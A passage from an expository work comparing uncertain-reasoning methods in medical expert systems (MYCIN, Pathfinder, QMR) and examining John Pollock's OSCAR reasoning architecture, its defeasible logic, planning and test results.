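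Both Pollock's side and its opponents can cite this episode. Van Melle found the correct rule using only his intuition that some results were bad, as a defender of untutored programming would hope. But Bayes' rule would have supplied the correct rule before MYCIN made the mistakes.

The translation shows that MYCIN still depended on the assumptions of simple Bayes, which the MYCIN group had hoped to avoid. Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the findings are independent both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. With more than two possible diseases, this assumption is stronger than the one simple Bayes makes, because the patients without a given disease are a mixture of people with all the others.

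MYCIN also appeared to do without any estimate of how common each disease is, but a program that ranks diseases by their certainty factors alone in effect assumes that they are all equally common. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 25 raises the probability of a disease to .96 if half of comparable patients have it, but only to about .20 if one in 100 does. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz give the example of glandular fever (mononucleosis), which is fairly common, and Hodgkin's disease, a rare cancer. The two can look alike in a lymph node.

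Some certainty factors also contained hidden value judgements. The rule that suggests treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas* gives the bacterium extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Decision theory would separate the probability of the infection from the harm of missing it. If a safe and effective drug became available, a programmer could then change the estimate of harm without changing the medical evidence.

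Heckerman and colleagues use the case of a patient who may have appendicitis to illustrate the most serious problem. Suppose a program contains the rule "if peritonitis, then appendicitis" with a factor of .7. Peritonitis is an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, which a burst appendix can cause. The program then learns that the patient has vaginal bleeding. This makes a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) more likely, which makes peritonitis more likely because the rupture also causes it. The rule then implies that appendicitis is more likely too, but it actually becomes less likely, because the ectopic pregnancy would explain the peritonitis.

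An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. In a hypothetical group of 100 women with peritonitis, 60 have appendicitis, 20 have a ruptured ectopic pregnancy and 20 have something else. Vaginal bleeding occurs in 3 of the women with appendicitis, 15 of those with an ectopic pregnancy and 2 of the others. Only 3 of the 20 women who bleed have appendicitis, so the bleeding lowers its probability from 60% to 15%.

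Rules in logic don't have this weakness. If two lines are parallel, they don't intersect, no matter how we learned that they are parallel or what else we know. MYCIN's designers made uncertain rules independent of context in the same way, which made it easy to add or remove them one at a time. But the strength of uncertain evidence depends on how it arose and what else is known, so this design led to wrong conclusions in cases like this one.

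### The Pathfinder experiment

None of this shows that the errors matter in practice. The Pathfinder project, which began in 1983, produced the most direct evidence that they can matter. Pathfinder helps pathologists identify diseases from slides of lymph nodes, which non-specialists often fail to do. In one study of almost 9,000 malignant lymphomas, experts had to change general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases in up to 65% of cases.

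The first version of the team's program used if–then rules, and its irrelevant questions annoyed the team's expert, Bharat Nathwani. The second used a method inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory, and he was satisfied with its diagnoses. The team then switched the program to simple Bayes without telling him. After several cases he said, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

Heckerman (1988, reissued 2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, followed up the anecdote with a formal test. He used a version of Pathfinder that covered 51 diseases and more than 130 findings. Nathwani had estimated how often each finding occurs in each disease, and three methods worked from these same estimates:

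1. *Simple Bayes* multiplies the frequency of a disease by the probability of each finding in that disease, then scales the results so that they sum to one.
2. *The odds-likelihood method* multiplies the odds of each disease by likelihood ratios, which makes it a close relative of MYCIN's certainty factors. The resulting probabilities usually don't sum to one, so the program scales them afterwards.
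3. *The naive Dempster–Shafer method* treats each finding as support for a disease, and combines positive support by the same formula as MYCIN.

The third method represented Dempster–Shafer theory poorly. The theory is attractive, as Gordon and Shortliffe explain in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, because it can assign belief to a group of diseases without dividing it among them. Evidence might support "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to degree .6 and leave the other .4 uncommitted. Pathfinder's version never used groups of diseases. It set a finding's support for a disease equal to the probability of the disease given that finding, which leads to two mistakes. Suppose a disease has a probability of .3 and ten findings have no bearing on it. Each still counts as support of .3, and together they raise the score to 1 − .7^10, or .97, before scaling. The second mistake is that a finding that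 rules a disease out adds zero support and leaves its score unchanged.

Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from a library of difficult slides that other pathologists had sent to Nathwani, with no two diagnoses the same. A junior pathologist examined each slide and entered what she saw. Nathwani received only her list of findings, so that he had the same information as the program, and assigned probabilities to the diseases. These probabilities were the first gold standard. He then saw the three methods' results in random order, without labels, rated each from 0 to 10 for how well it reflected his beliefs, and gave his probabilities again. This second gold standard was meant to catch anything he had overlooked the first time, but it hardly differed from the first.

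The study excluded two cases because Nathwani found their lists of findings confusing. In both, simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method gave every disease a probability of zero. Excluding these cases favoured the Bayesian methods, but not by enough to change the ranking. Even if the naive method had diagnosed both correctly, it would have matched the standard in 14 of 26 cases, compared with 17 for the others.

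Heckerman also wanted to know how much the errors would harm a patient. Mistaking a harmless condition for cat-scratch disease means a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, while mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection can be fatal. He asked Nathwani to imagine being the patient and to value each mistake in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of immediate, painless death. Nathwani would pay about $10 to avoid one micromort and $100 to avoid the antibiotics, so the cat-scratch mistake is worth 10 micromorts. The results below compare each method with the second gold standard, and the average losses and ratings are weighted by how common the diseases are.

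| Method | Diagnoses matching the standard, of 24 | Average loss from errors, in micromorts | Nathwani's rating, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes, most probable disease | 17 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Simple Bayes, highest expected utility | 17 | 811 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 12 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

The naive method exposed the patient to almost 10,000 micromorts more than simple Bayes, or about an additional 1 in 100 risk of death. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). With the knowledge held constant, the choice of method made a significant difference, although researchers at the AI workshops on uncertainty had argued that it does not in large, realistic systems.

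Choosing by expected utility brought almost no benefit. It matched the standard in the same number of cases and saved 20 micromorts, which is not a significant difference. In 20 of the 24 cases, at least 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so there was seldom a real choice to make. The theory could matter more where the evidence leaves two very different treatments open. For example, if a patient has a .9 probability of glandular fever and .1 of Hodgkin's disease, whether to start chemotherapy depends on how that patient feels about the possible outcomes. The Pathfinder team found that the program's recommended diagnoses changed with the patient's utilities, so they did not let it recommend any.

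The comparison between simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method is the most relevant to certainty factors. The two methods led to the same number of correct diagnoses and the same loss. They differed only in Nathwani's ratings, and the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.07). Later accounts suggest a larger difference. Heckerman and colleagues, for example, cite the experiment as showing that simple Bayes was more accurate than the certainty-factor model.

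In theory, simple Bayes should do better. If three diseases are equally common, and ten findings each have a probability of .8 in the first disease, .6 in the second and .2 in the third, simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of .95 after all ten are observed. The odds-likelihood method gives it .57 and the second disease .43, because it compares each disease with the average of the others, and the third disease lowers that average for both. With more such findings, its probability for the first disease falls back towards one half instead of rising towards one. Yet Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood result in 5 of the 24 cases. Some findings in Pathfinder were still related, so simple Bayes counted evidence twice and became overconfident. The odds-likelihood method's tendency to understate differences between diseases partly offset this effect.

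The experiment measured success by agreement with one expert, Nathwani, who had also supplied the probabilities and utilities. It therefore shows that Bayes' rule combined his estimates in a way he accepted, but not that it found the right disease. Simple Bayes came closest to his judgment, which is evidence against the common defence that the rival schemes are closer to how experts think. But his reactions were not stable. He gave the naive method almost zero out of ten, although a method of the same kind had satisfied him a few years earlier. Heckerman called that method "fraught with difficulties" and warned against extending the results beyond lymph nodes. He concluded only that the choice of method *can* affect performance.

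### Belief networks

Simple Bayes still assumed that findings were independent, but many findings in lymph nodes are not. In certain diseases, for example, an abundance of follicles (round clusters of cells) makes it much more likely that the channels between them have been partly or wholly destroyed. The Pathfinder team therefore used a belief network, a diagram of points, one for each variable, with arrows between some of them. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The builder asserts some conditional independence wherever there is no arrow. The probability of any full set of values, one for each variable, is the product of the matching entries from all the tables.

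The appendicitis example needs four variables. Arrows run from appendicitis and from ectopic pregnancy to peritonitis, and from ectopic pregnancy to bleeding. The network requires eight numbers: one for each of the first two variables, four for peritonitis and two for bleeding. A complete table of the 16 combinations requires 15. The saving grows quickly with more variables, which partly answers Pollock's objection that no agent could store a complete probability distribution. Calculating with a large network can still take too long, however. The network also handles the case that the rule could not handle. When the user reports bleeding in a patient with peritonitis, ectopic pregnancy becomes more probable and appendicitis less probable, without any special instruction.

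A network also lets experts state their knowledge in the direction they find easiest. Doctors are generally more comfortable estimating how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly the symptom points to the disease, because the second figure also depends on how common the disease and its rivals are. Nathwani had kept insisting that his estimates of the first kind were more reliable. Certainty factors require experts to give the second kind of estimate, but a network can calculate it from the first using Bayes' rule. Shortliffe, who had helped invent certainty factors, came to accept much of this criticism. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe conclude that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

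Nathwani estimated 13,736 of the 74,854 probabilities in Pathfinder's network, and the software calculated the rest. The network took about 85 hours to build, compared with 48 for the simple Bayes version. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared the two versions on 53 new referrals, again using Nathwani's judgement as the standard. The network agreed with his diagnosis in 50 cases and simple Bayes in 47. He rated the network's results about one point higher out of ten (p = 0.007). Measured by the patient's expected loss, the improvement was worth about $6,000 a case at his new price of $20 a micromort, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.08).

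Representing dependence accounted for only part of the gain. The authors looked for the cause in each of the 12 cases where Nathwani rated the network more than 1.5 points higher. Dependence between findings played a part in eight. In three of these, the pathologist had observed findings that were related. In the other five, the network helped indirectly, because Nathwani had made better estimates when he could consider one finding given another. For instance, he found it easier to judge the colour of a large cell once he had specified its type. He had also learned more about the diseases between the two versions. This comparison was therefore less controlled than the first, because the versions differed in knowledge as well as in theory.

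Heckerman and Nathwani explain that they could not use the patient's true disease as the standard because non-specialists misread slides. In a separate study that did use the true disease, these errors completely hid the difference between the two versions. A better way to combine findings therefore helps a patient only if the findings are recorded correctly.

### Evidence that the method matters less

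MYCIN is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a program needs a sound theory of probability to perform well. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases with those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and with the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one source was a computer. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the faculty, 62.5% for the best faculty member and 30% for the student. MYCIN and three of the five faculty members covered every treatable organism.

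MYCIN was clearly competitive with experts, though its lead of two ratings out of 80 over the best specialist means little with only ten cases. Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's performance mainly to its detailed, up-to-date knowledge and its systematic checking for rare diseases. That is closer to Lenat and Feigenbaum's explanation of why programs succeed than to Pollock's. Nobody ran the same rules with Bayes' rule in place of certainty factors, so we can't tell from this study whether MYCIN would have done better that way.

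A second experiment suggests that it would have made little difference. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten cases after rounding the certainty factors to coarser and coarser scales. With five intervals, for example, every factor became 0, .2, .4, .6, .8 or 1. Buchanan and Shortliffe report how many cases changed:

| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms, of 10 | Cases with a different treatment, of 10 |
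|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even when MYCIN's certainty factors were limited to 0, .5 and 1, seven patients would have received the same drugs. But this stability reflects MYCIN's task as much as its arithmetic. Most of its conclusions each came from a single rule, so it seldom needed to combine certainty factors. And because one antibiotic kills many kinds of bacteria, a wrong list of suspected bacteria often led to the right prescription. Pathfinder, by contrast, had to weigh many findings at once and name a disease. Buchanan and Shortliffe agreed that the certainty-factor model would be open to doubt if MYCIN had needed to pick a single best diagnosis.

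Belief networks also tolerate imprecise probabilities. In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996, reissued 2013) added random noise to the probabilities in three networks for liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 variables. Even at the lowest of the three noise levels, a typical disturbance could turn a probability of .8 into .98 or .29. They reported that the networks' diagnoses became only modestly worse, and concluded that identifying the right diseases, findings and connections is much more important than measuring the connections precisely.

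This removes one of the old objections to Bayesian programs, that nobody could supply such numbers accurately enough. The study does not show that Bayes' rule is dispensable, since every network in it used the rule. It measured success by the average probability that a network gave to the truth, which, as the authors point out, is a forgiving measure. Suppose 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. A program that always answers .7 scores .58, and so does one that randomly answers either .4 or 1, each half the time. A doctor would have good reason to prefer the first. The test cases came from the full network that the three smaller ones belonged to, so they could not reveal that network's errors about real patients.

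The strongest evidence against the Pathfinder result comes from QMR, a program that covers more than 600 diseases in internal medicine. Its designers ranked diseases with an improvised scoring scheme. A group including Heckerman and Henrion rebuilt it as a belief network, using the same estimates of how often diseases cause findings. Henrion and colleagues report that the two versions diagnosed about equally well, so switching to probability theory produced no visible gain. However, the network left out some of QMR's information, such as links between diseases, which put it at a disadvantage.

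Heckerman and Randolph Miller had shown that QMR's scoring scheme is equivalent to the odds-likelihood method. The tie therefore agrees with the 17–17 result in lymph nodes, since replacing a scheme that already approximates Bayes' rule brings little improvement. The naive Dempster–Shafer method did badly because it departed much further from Bayes' rule, and a designer who had compared the two on paper would have noticed that the method ignored findings that exclude a disease. This is good evidence for the weak version of Pollock's claim, in which designers use a theory to check their shortcuts. The main support for the strong version, in which the program itself must reason by the theory, is the belief network's lead of three cases in 53, and part of that lead came from better estimates.

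## A theory of rationality built as a program

Each of the medical programs applied one norm to one narrow task. Pollock wanted a single program that could reason rationally about anything, and he worked on that program, OSCAR, from the mid-1980s until his death in 2009. OSCAR is the most direct test of the strong version of his claim.

*OSCAR*, Pollock's long overview of the system, starts from how little any agent knows. Someone who wants to adopt a kitten knows a few facts about a few kittens and nothing about the rest, yet can still make a reasonable choice. Most planning programs of the time were designed as if they had every relevant fact, an assumption Pollock called "simply preposterous". An agent that knows so little can't rely on deduction alone and has to reason defeasibly.

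### Reasons and defeaters

OSCAR builds arguments, which are chains of inferences that start from premises or perceptions. Some inferences are deductive, while others rest on defeasible reasons, which support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Pollock first used the idea in 1967 for perception, treating "x looks red to me" as a reason to believe that x is red.

New information can defeat such a reason in two ways. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, as when a reliable colleague says that the object isn't red. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion. If the agent learns that a red lamp is shining on the object, it should stop inferring the object's colour from how it looks, because a white object would look red too. But the lamp gives the agent no reason to think the object isn't red. Hitchcock reported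 that AI researchers adopted this distinction almost universally.

Reasons also have strengths, which Pollock measured against inferences from statistics. If 90% of As are Bs, learning that something is an A gives a reason of strength 2 × (.9 − .5) = .8 to believe it is a B. At 50% the strength is zero. An argument is as strong as its weakest premise or inference. Each of the engineer's 100 premises, at 99%, has a strength of .98, so the result for the girder also has a strength of .98.

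Pollock was less sure how the theory should handle the strengths of arguments. He at first held that a defeater too weak to overturn an argument has no effect on it, but later decided that it can reduce the argument's strength. He wrote that he was "not confident that OSCAR does this correctly", referring to the way it handles strengths.

### Deciding which arguments stand

OSCAR records its arguments in an *inference graph*, a diagram in which one kind of arrow shows what supports a conclusion and another shows what defeats an inference. Four rules then determine what the agent should accept:

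1. A conclusion stands if it is a starting point or if at least one argument for it stands, and otherwise it falls.
2. An argument stands if every inference in it stands, and otherwise it falls.
3. An argument falls if some argument that stands supports a defeater for one of its inferences.
4. An argument stands if no argument that stands supports a defeater for any of its inferences.

Suppose a box looks red, the lamp above it is labelled "red light", and an electrician says that the label is wrong. Nothing defeats the electrician's testimony, so it stands under rule 4. The argument from the label that the light is red is therefore defeated under rule 3. The inference from the box's look to its colour then has no undefeated defeater, so the agent may conclude that the box is red.

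The rules don't settle cases in which arguments defeat each other. In Pollock's example, Jones walks into a windowless room and says that it is raining. Smith, who is just as reliable, follows him in and says that it isn't. Two ways of marking these arguments obey all four rules. Either Jones's argument stands and Smith's falls, or the reverse. Pollock proposed considering every such marking and accepting an argument only if it stands in all of them. Neither argument does, so the agent should have no opinion about the rain. Pollock called this *collective defeat*.

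Collective defeat also gave him a solution to the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a .999999 probability of losing, which is an excellent reason to believe that it will lose. But an agent that believes this of every ticket must conclude that no ticket will win, even though it knows that one will.

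However, the agent can also argue that any given ticket will win, because all the others will lose and one has to win. This rebuts the argument that the ticket will lose. There are a million ways to mark the arguments, each with a different ticket as the winner, so the agent shouldn't conclude that any particular ticket will lose. It can still conclude that each ticket is very unlikely to win, which causes no contradiction and is all it needs to decide whether to buy one.

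A harder version of the paradox refuted the theory that Pollock had published in 1986. In this version, the agent knows about the lottery only from a newspaper. It has a million arguments, one for each ticket, that the ticket will lose. If it combines them, it can infer that no ticket will win and therefore that the newspaper is wrong. But nobody should doubt a report of a lottery just because it has many tickets. The 1995 theory gives the right answer. In every marking, one of the million arguments is defeated, so the argument that combines them is defeated too, and the agent can still believe the report.

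Some arguments defeat themselves. If a man says that he is an unreliable witness and the agent believes him, the agent has an undercutting defeater for believing him. No marking of the whole graph obeys the rules in this case, so Pollock used markings that cover as much of the graph as possible. The agent then accepts that the man spoke but not what he said. According to Pollock, Reiter's default logic can't separate these two conclusions.

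Pollock judged such a theory by whether it gives the right answer where people have clear intuitions, but not every case is clear. Suppose one reliable person says that a train leaves from platform 1 and another says platform 2. "It leaves from platform 1 or 2" holds in both markings, but a different argument supports it in each. OSCAR rejects it because Pollock required a single argument that stands in both, though a traveller in a hurry would probably still head for those two platforms.

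### Why no conclusion is final

Pollock gave OSCAR the language of first-order logic, which includes "all" and "some", because an agent that knows any science or mathematics needs it. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every sentence in this language, whether it follows from given premises. But a program can list the sentences that do follow by searching through the possible proofs one at a time and adding each sentence it finds a proof for. Every consequence eventually appears on the list, and none ever has to be removed.

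No program can make such a list of defeasible conclusions. A conclusion belongs on it only if no successful argument against it exists, and the search for such an argument may never end. If the program doesn't wait for the search to end, it will list some conclusions that it later has to remove. Reiter and Israel both noted this in 1980.

The best a program can do is keep revising its list of conclusions. Pollock showed that it can do this so that every conclusion that belongs on the list eventually stays on it, and every other conclusion eventually stays off it. But the program generally can't tell when a conclusion has settled, so OSCAR acts on its current conclusions and keeps reasoning indefinitely. Pollock called its reasoning "doubly defeasible" because a conclusion can be overturned by new information or by more reasoning about the old information.

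OSCAR complicates Pollock's claim that a correct theory of rationality must be implementable. The program computes what is *justified* at a given moment. Its reasoning aims at what is *warranted*, meaning what would stand after all possible reasoning, but it can only approximate this. Pollock could fairly answer that a theory for real agents should tell them what to believe now. But his theory doesn't guarantee how good those beliefs will be at a deadline. An agent with one second to act may hold many beliefs that another second of thought would overturn.

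OSCAR's solution to the Yale shooting problem shows a conclusion falling in this way. Pollock used three defeasible principles:

1. *Temporal projection:* if something is true now, that is a reason to believe it will be true later. The reason gets weaker as the interval gets longer.
2. *Causal implication:* if an action has a certain effect under certain conditions, and someone does it under those conditions, that is a reason to believe the effect will follow.
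3. *Causal undercutting:* if an action ends some state of affairs, this undercuts the projection that the state will continue.

At time 20, Jones is alive and the gun is loaded. Someone fires it at him at time 30, and a shot from a loaded gun kills within 10 units of time. OSCAR has to work out whether Jones is alive at time 50. It first projects that Jones stays alive, and answers yes. It then projects that the gun is still loaded at time 30, infers that the shot kills him, and finds that this undercuts the first projection. It changes its answer to no without receiving any new information.

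Causal implication runs only from causes to effects, much like the one-way rules Lifschitz described, so OSCAR can't infer from Jones's survival that the gun was unloaded. Temporal projection also weakens over time, which helps OSCAR reason about a gun that someone loaded years ago.

Hanks and McDermott's complaint about axioms chosen to yield the right answer could be made against Pollock's third principle, but it would not have bothered him, because he tested his theories against intuitions. A more practical limitation is that the user has to tell OSCAR which properties tend to persist.

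### The dispute with Bayesians

Pollock thought that Bayesian agents were impossible to build. An agent that gives a probability to every statement that can be built from 300 simple propositions may need a separate probability for each way the 300 could be true or false. There are 2^300 of these, or about 10^90, which is more than the estimated 10^80 to 10^85 elementary particles in the universe.

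Belief networks avoid this explosion where many propositions are independent, as in Pathfinder. Pollock knew about such networks and devised a problem that he thought they couldn't handle.

A table holds 300 numbered blocks, and a panel has a button for each. Pressing a button costs the agent $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the matching block. The agent earns $100 if the arm succeeds. Half the blocks are greasy. The arm always removes a block that isn't greasy, but removes a greasy one with a probability of only 0.1. The agent has 300 chances to press a button, and between presses it can pay $1 to see which blocks are left.

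Most people quickly find the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. The first press removes a block with probability .5 × 1 + .5 × .1 = .55, so the plan earns an average of 300 × (.55 × 100 − 2) = $15,900. Pressing a button again is worth at most .1 × 100 − 2 = $8, because only greasy blocks can remain after a first press. A first press is worth $53 on average, and $8 even if the block is greasy. With 300 presses and 300 buttons, the agent therefore gains nothing by repeating a press or paying to look.

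Pollock reported that most existing planners couldn't even encode this problem. He explained that the probability of removing a given block might depend on which other blocks are on the table. There are 2^300 possible sets of blocks, and the laws of probability don't let an agent derive the probability for one set from the probability for another. He concluded that a belief network for the problem would be "impossibly large".

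That doesn't follow, because nothing in the story suggests that the blocks affect one another. In *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock (2007) listed four general probabilities that "completely describe the problem": how often a block is greasy, how often a press removes a greasy block, how often it removes any other block, and how often a removed block stays off the table. A programmer can put these into one small network for a typical block and use 300 copies of it. If exactly 150 blocks are greasy, the blocks aren't quite independent, but adding a variable that counts the greasy ones is enough to handle this.

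Pollock may well have been right about the planners he surveyed, particularly those that had to map every possible state of the table. But his example shows a limit of those programs rather than of probability theory. He still has a point about who assumes that the blocks are unrelated. In the small network, the programmer noticed this and built it in. Pollock wanted an agent that could make the assumption itself in a situation no programmer had foreseen, and drop it if contrary evidence turned up.

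### Filling in missing probabilities

For this purpose Pollock used the rule that he had derived for cases like the patient with two positive tests. Suppose a hypothesis has a base rate of *a*, which one finding changes to *r* and another to *s*. If both findings are present, the agent should expect the probability to be

Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / [a(1 − r − s) + rs]

Another version of that example keeps the base rate at .6 and the second test at .75 but changes the first to .8. For a patient who is positive on both, the rule gives .24/.27, or .889. Pollock's long overview gives .923, which is the value for a base rate of .5. A shorter paper of the same name, Pollock (2007), *OSCAR*, gives the correct figure.

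It is easy to leave out the base rate, and doing so can cause serious errors. If a disease has a base rate of .1 and each positive test alone raises the probability to .4, two positive tests raise it to .8. With a base rate of .5, the formula instead gives .31, which is lower than the probability after one positive test. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern pointed out to Pollock that with a base rate of .5 the rule is the same as Dempster's rule, the standard way of combining evidence in Dempster–Shafer theory.

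The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. Probabilities of .8, .75 and .6 correspond to odds of 4, 3 and 1.5 to 1. The first two both include the base rate, which is the third, so multiplying them counts it twice and we have to divide by it once. This gives 4 × 3 / 1.5 = 8, or a probability of .889. Simple Bayes would give the same answer. Pollock proved in *Joint Probabilities* that his rule is exact when the findings are independent both among cases where the hypothesis is true and among those where it is false.

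Pollock added a reason for making the assumption. A subset of 10 million objects can have any size, but about 99% of the possible subsets have a size within .08% of 5 million. He applied the same reasoning to all the ways of choosing groups from a large population that fit the known values of *r*, *s* and *a*. In nearly all of them, the unknown probability is very close to the value his rule gives, and that share approaches 100% as the population grows.

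One obvious objection is that this counts every possible grouping once, as if symptoms and diseases were chosen at random. Pollock replied that his theorem assumes nothing about random choice, because it only concerns proportions. That is true of the theorem, but to apply it to a real disease, the agent must also assume that the disease resembles the typical case. Pollock allowed such inferences only for "projectible" properties, roughly those suitable for generalizing from experience. He admitted that nobody had a good analysis of projectibility, and assumed without argument that his own cases qualified.

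He also found exceptions to the rule. Poison and a gunshot can each cause death, but if we know that a dead man was shot, we have less reason to suspect poison. So the two causes are not independent among the dead, and the rule gives too high a probability of death for someone who was both poisoned and shot.

Rival diagnoses are a more common problem. Suppose two tests each bear on both lung cancer and viral pneumonia. Pollock proved that the tests usually can't satisfy his independence condition for both diseases at once, so the agent shouldn't assume it for either. He derived replacement equations for this case, but they have no general solution, so a computer has to solve them numerically each time. Since doctors nearly always have to choose between rival diagnoses, the simple rule covers less of medicine than his example suggests.

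Pollock tested the rule on 13 people. Each person scanned 100 lists of words for "box" and "cat", with five seconds per list. For every pair of people, he used the rule to predict how often a word was absent when both had failed to see it. The measured frequencies averaged .995 of the predicted ones. The predictions were very accurate, but people who read separately are close to independent, so this was a favourable case for the rule.

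Pollock had a more basic disagreement with Bayesians, who treat the degree to which a belief is justified as a probability. He argued that a real agent can't have the kind of probabilities they need, and that its degrees of justification follow the weakest-link principle instead. One strange result is that his theory lets the engineer accept the size of the girder, even though at least one of the premises is probably false if they are independent, but doesn't let anyone accept that a lottery ticket with a .999999 probability of losing will lose.

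Hitchcock also objected that Pollock never answered the standard argument for the laws of probability, which is that anyone who violates them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't would pay $6 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains, and another $6 for a bet that pays $10 if it doesn't. They are certain to lose $2. Hitchcock observed that if Pollock was right, this argument must contain a flaw that no one had found. One possible answer is that Pollock's degrees of justification aren't betting odds, since he used a separate, objective kind of probability for decisions. But then his agent still needs many probabilities, and has to estimate most of them with rules like the one above.

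### Good plans instead of the best plan

Pollock argued that agents should choose whole plans, rather than follow the norm of choosing the action with the highest expected utility. He also argued that they can't just compare the expected utilities of separate plans, because plans interact. Suppose a trip to the pharmacy is worth $8 to someone but costs $9 in time and fares, so it isn't worth making on its own. If they are already going to the bank next door, adding the pharmacy costs only $1 more and leaves them $7 better off.

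His alternative was *locally global planning*, which he summarized in the abstracts collected in *Publications* (Pollock, 2013). The agent has one master plan that contains everything it intends to do. It judges a new plan by how much adding it would raise the master plan's expected utility, and keeps looking for improvements as time allows. It never has to find the best master plan, which may not exist and which no real agent could find if it did.

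This is much more practical than searching for the optimum, but a planner that looks for small improvements can miss a large one. If two errands are worth $5 each, and a trip costs $6 for one or $7 for both, a planner that evaluates one errand at a time rejects both. It gains $3 only if it also evaluates the combined trip. Pollock was still designing a planner based on this theory of decision when he wrote his overview of OSCAR, so the theory had not yet passed the test he set for other people's theories.

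### What the tests measured

OSCAR's best results came from theorem proving. Geoff Sutcliffe, a founder of a standard library of test problems, selected 212 of them and challenged Pollock to run OSCAR on the same hardware as Otter, a leading theorem prover. OSCAR was on average 40 times faster, even though Pollock had written it in LISP, which he considered much slower than Otter's language, C. OSCAR also solved 16 problems that Otter did not, and failed on 3 that Otter solved.

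Pollock credited OSCAR's reasoning both forwards from the premises and backwards from the question. Anyone who knows *P* and *Q* can infer "*P* and *Q*", then "*P* and *Q*, and *P*", and so on forever. OSCAR makes such an inference only when working backwards shows that the inference is needed. This partly answers Doyle's complaint that logic doesn't determine which sound inferences are worth making.

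But all 212 problems were deductive, with no defeaters, probabilities or decisions. The results therefore show that Pollock wrote a good search procedure, not that his theory of rationality improved anything. An average speed ratio can also depend heavily on a few problems that one program solves very slowly.

The planner is a better test of the theory because it reasons defeasibly, which means it assumes that a plan will work until it finds a threat to it. In one small example, the goal is to know the time. OSCAR works backwards from reading a clock to going to the clock, and from there to being in the library, where it already is. Pollock called this planner "not particularly impressive" and judged it roughly equal to UCPOP, the 1992 program he had modelled it on. On the project's website, however, he called it "surprisingly efficient".

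Newer planners could solve much harder problems than OSCAR could. Pollock thought the comparison unfair, because they needed complete information about the situation and OSCAR did not. His objection was reasonable, but proving it would have required comparing both kinds of planner on a task with important facts missing, and he reported no such experiment in his overview.

OSCAR also had no sensors and no way to act, so nobody could test it as an agent in the world. Pollock described the architecture as "the skeleton of an agent". It was complete by the early 1990s except for *reflexive cognition*, which would let the agent decide what to think about next, as a student does by answering the easy exam questions first. This would have been Pollock's fullest answer to Doyle. Without it, OSCAR worked through its tasks in a preset order of priority.

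### Criticism and legacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes two criticisms of OSCAR. First, its language cannot express some of the concepts that people reason with, such as what another person believes or what would have happened under different circumstances. Second, Pollock developed the system on simple puzzles, and it is unclear whether it could handle harder ones. Both criticisms apply to the program as he left it, and a richer language would make the search for defeaters even harder.

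Hitchcock (2001), in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, considered OSCAR's model of practical reasoning better than the usual ones, which explain action by beliefs and desires, sometimes with intentions added. OSCAR's model also includes, for instance, the agent's liking for its present situation and for particular features of situations. But Hitchcock found the model "solipsistic", "egoistic" and "unsocial". This is a serious problem because Pollock meant OSCAR to help people think and decide, yet its purpose as an agent is to make the world more to its own liking.

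Development stopped when Pollock died. The code on the project's website dates from August 2005, and his widow, Lilian Jacques, kept it available for teaching and research. Kevin O'Neill later got the system running again, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports promising first experiments in planning.

Pollock's theory has had more influence than his program. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung published a general theory of argumentation based only on which arguments attack which others, regardless of their content. An agent looks for a set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together defeat every argument against them. Other researchers later proved that Pollock's 1986 theory was equivalent to one version of Dung's approach, and that his 1995 theory was equivalent to another, now called preferred semantics, in which the agent makes such sets as large as possible.

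These proofs show that Pollock had independently reached ideas that a whole field came to use, but they don't show that the ideas are correct. Pollock kept finding faults in them, and in one of his last papers he proposed yet another way of deciding which arguments to accept, to avoid what he called "clear counter-examples to all existing semantics".

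## What rational belief and choice cost to compute

Pollock objected to Bayesian agents mainly because they might need to store more numbers than the universe has particles. But even an agent with few beliefs, all of which fit easily in memory, can take too long to calculate with them. Mathematicians have proved several results about how long such calculations take, and these results are the best evidence on the second claim in Pollock's diagnosis, that a computer can run a theory of rationality.

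### Checking beliefs for consistency

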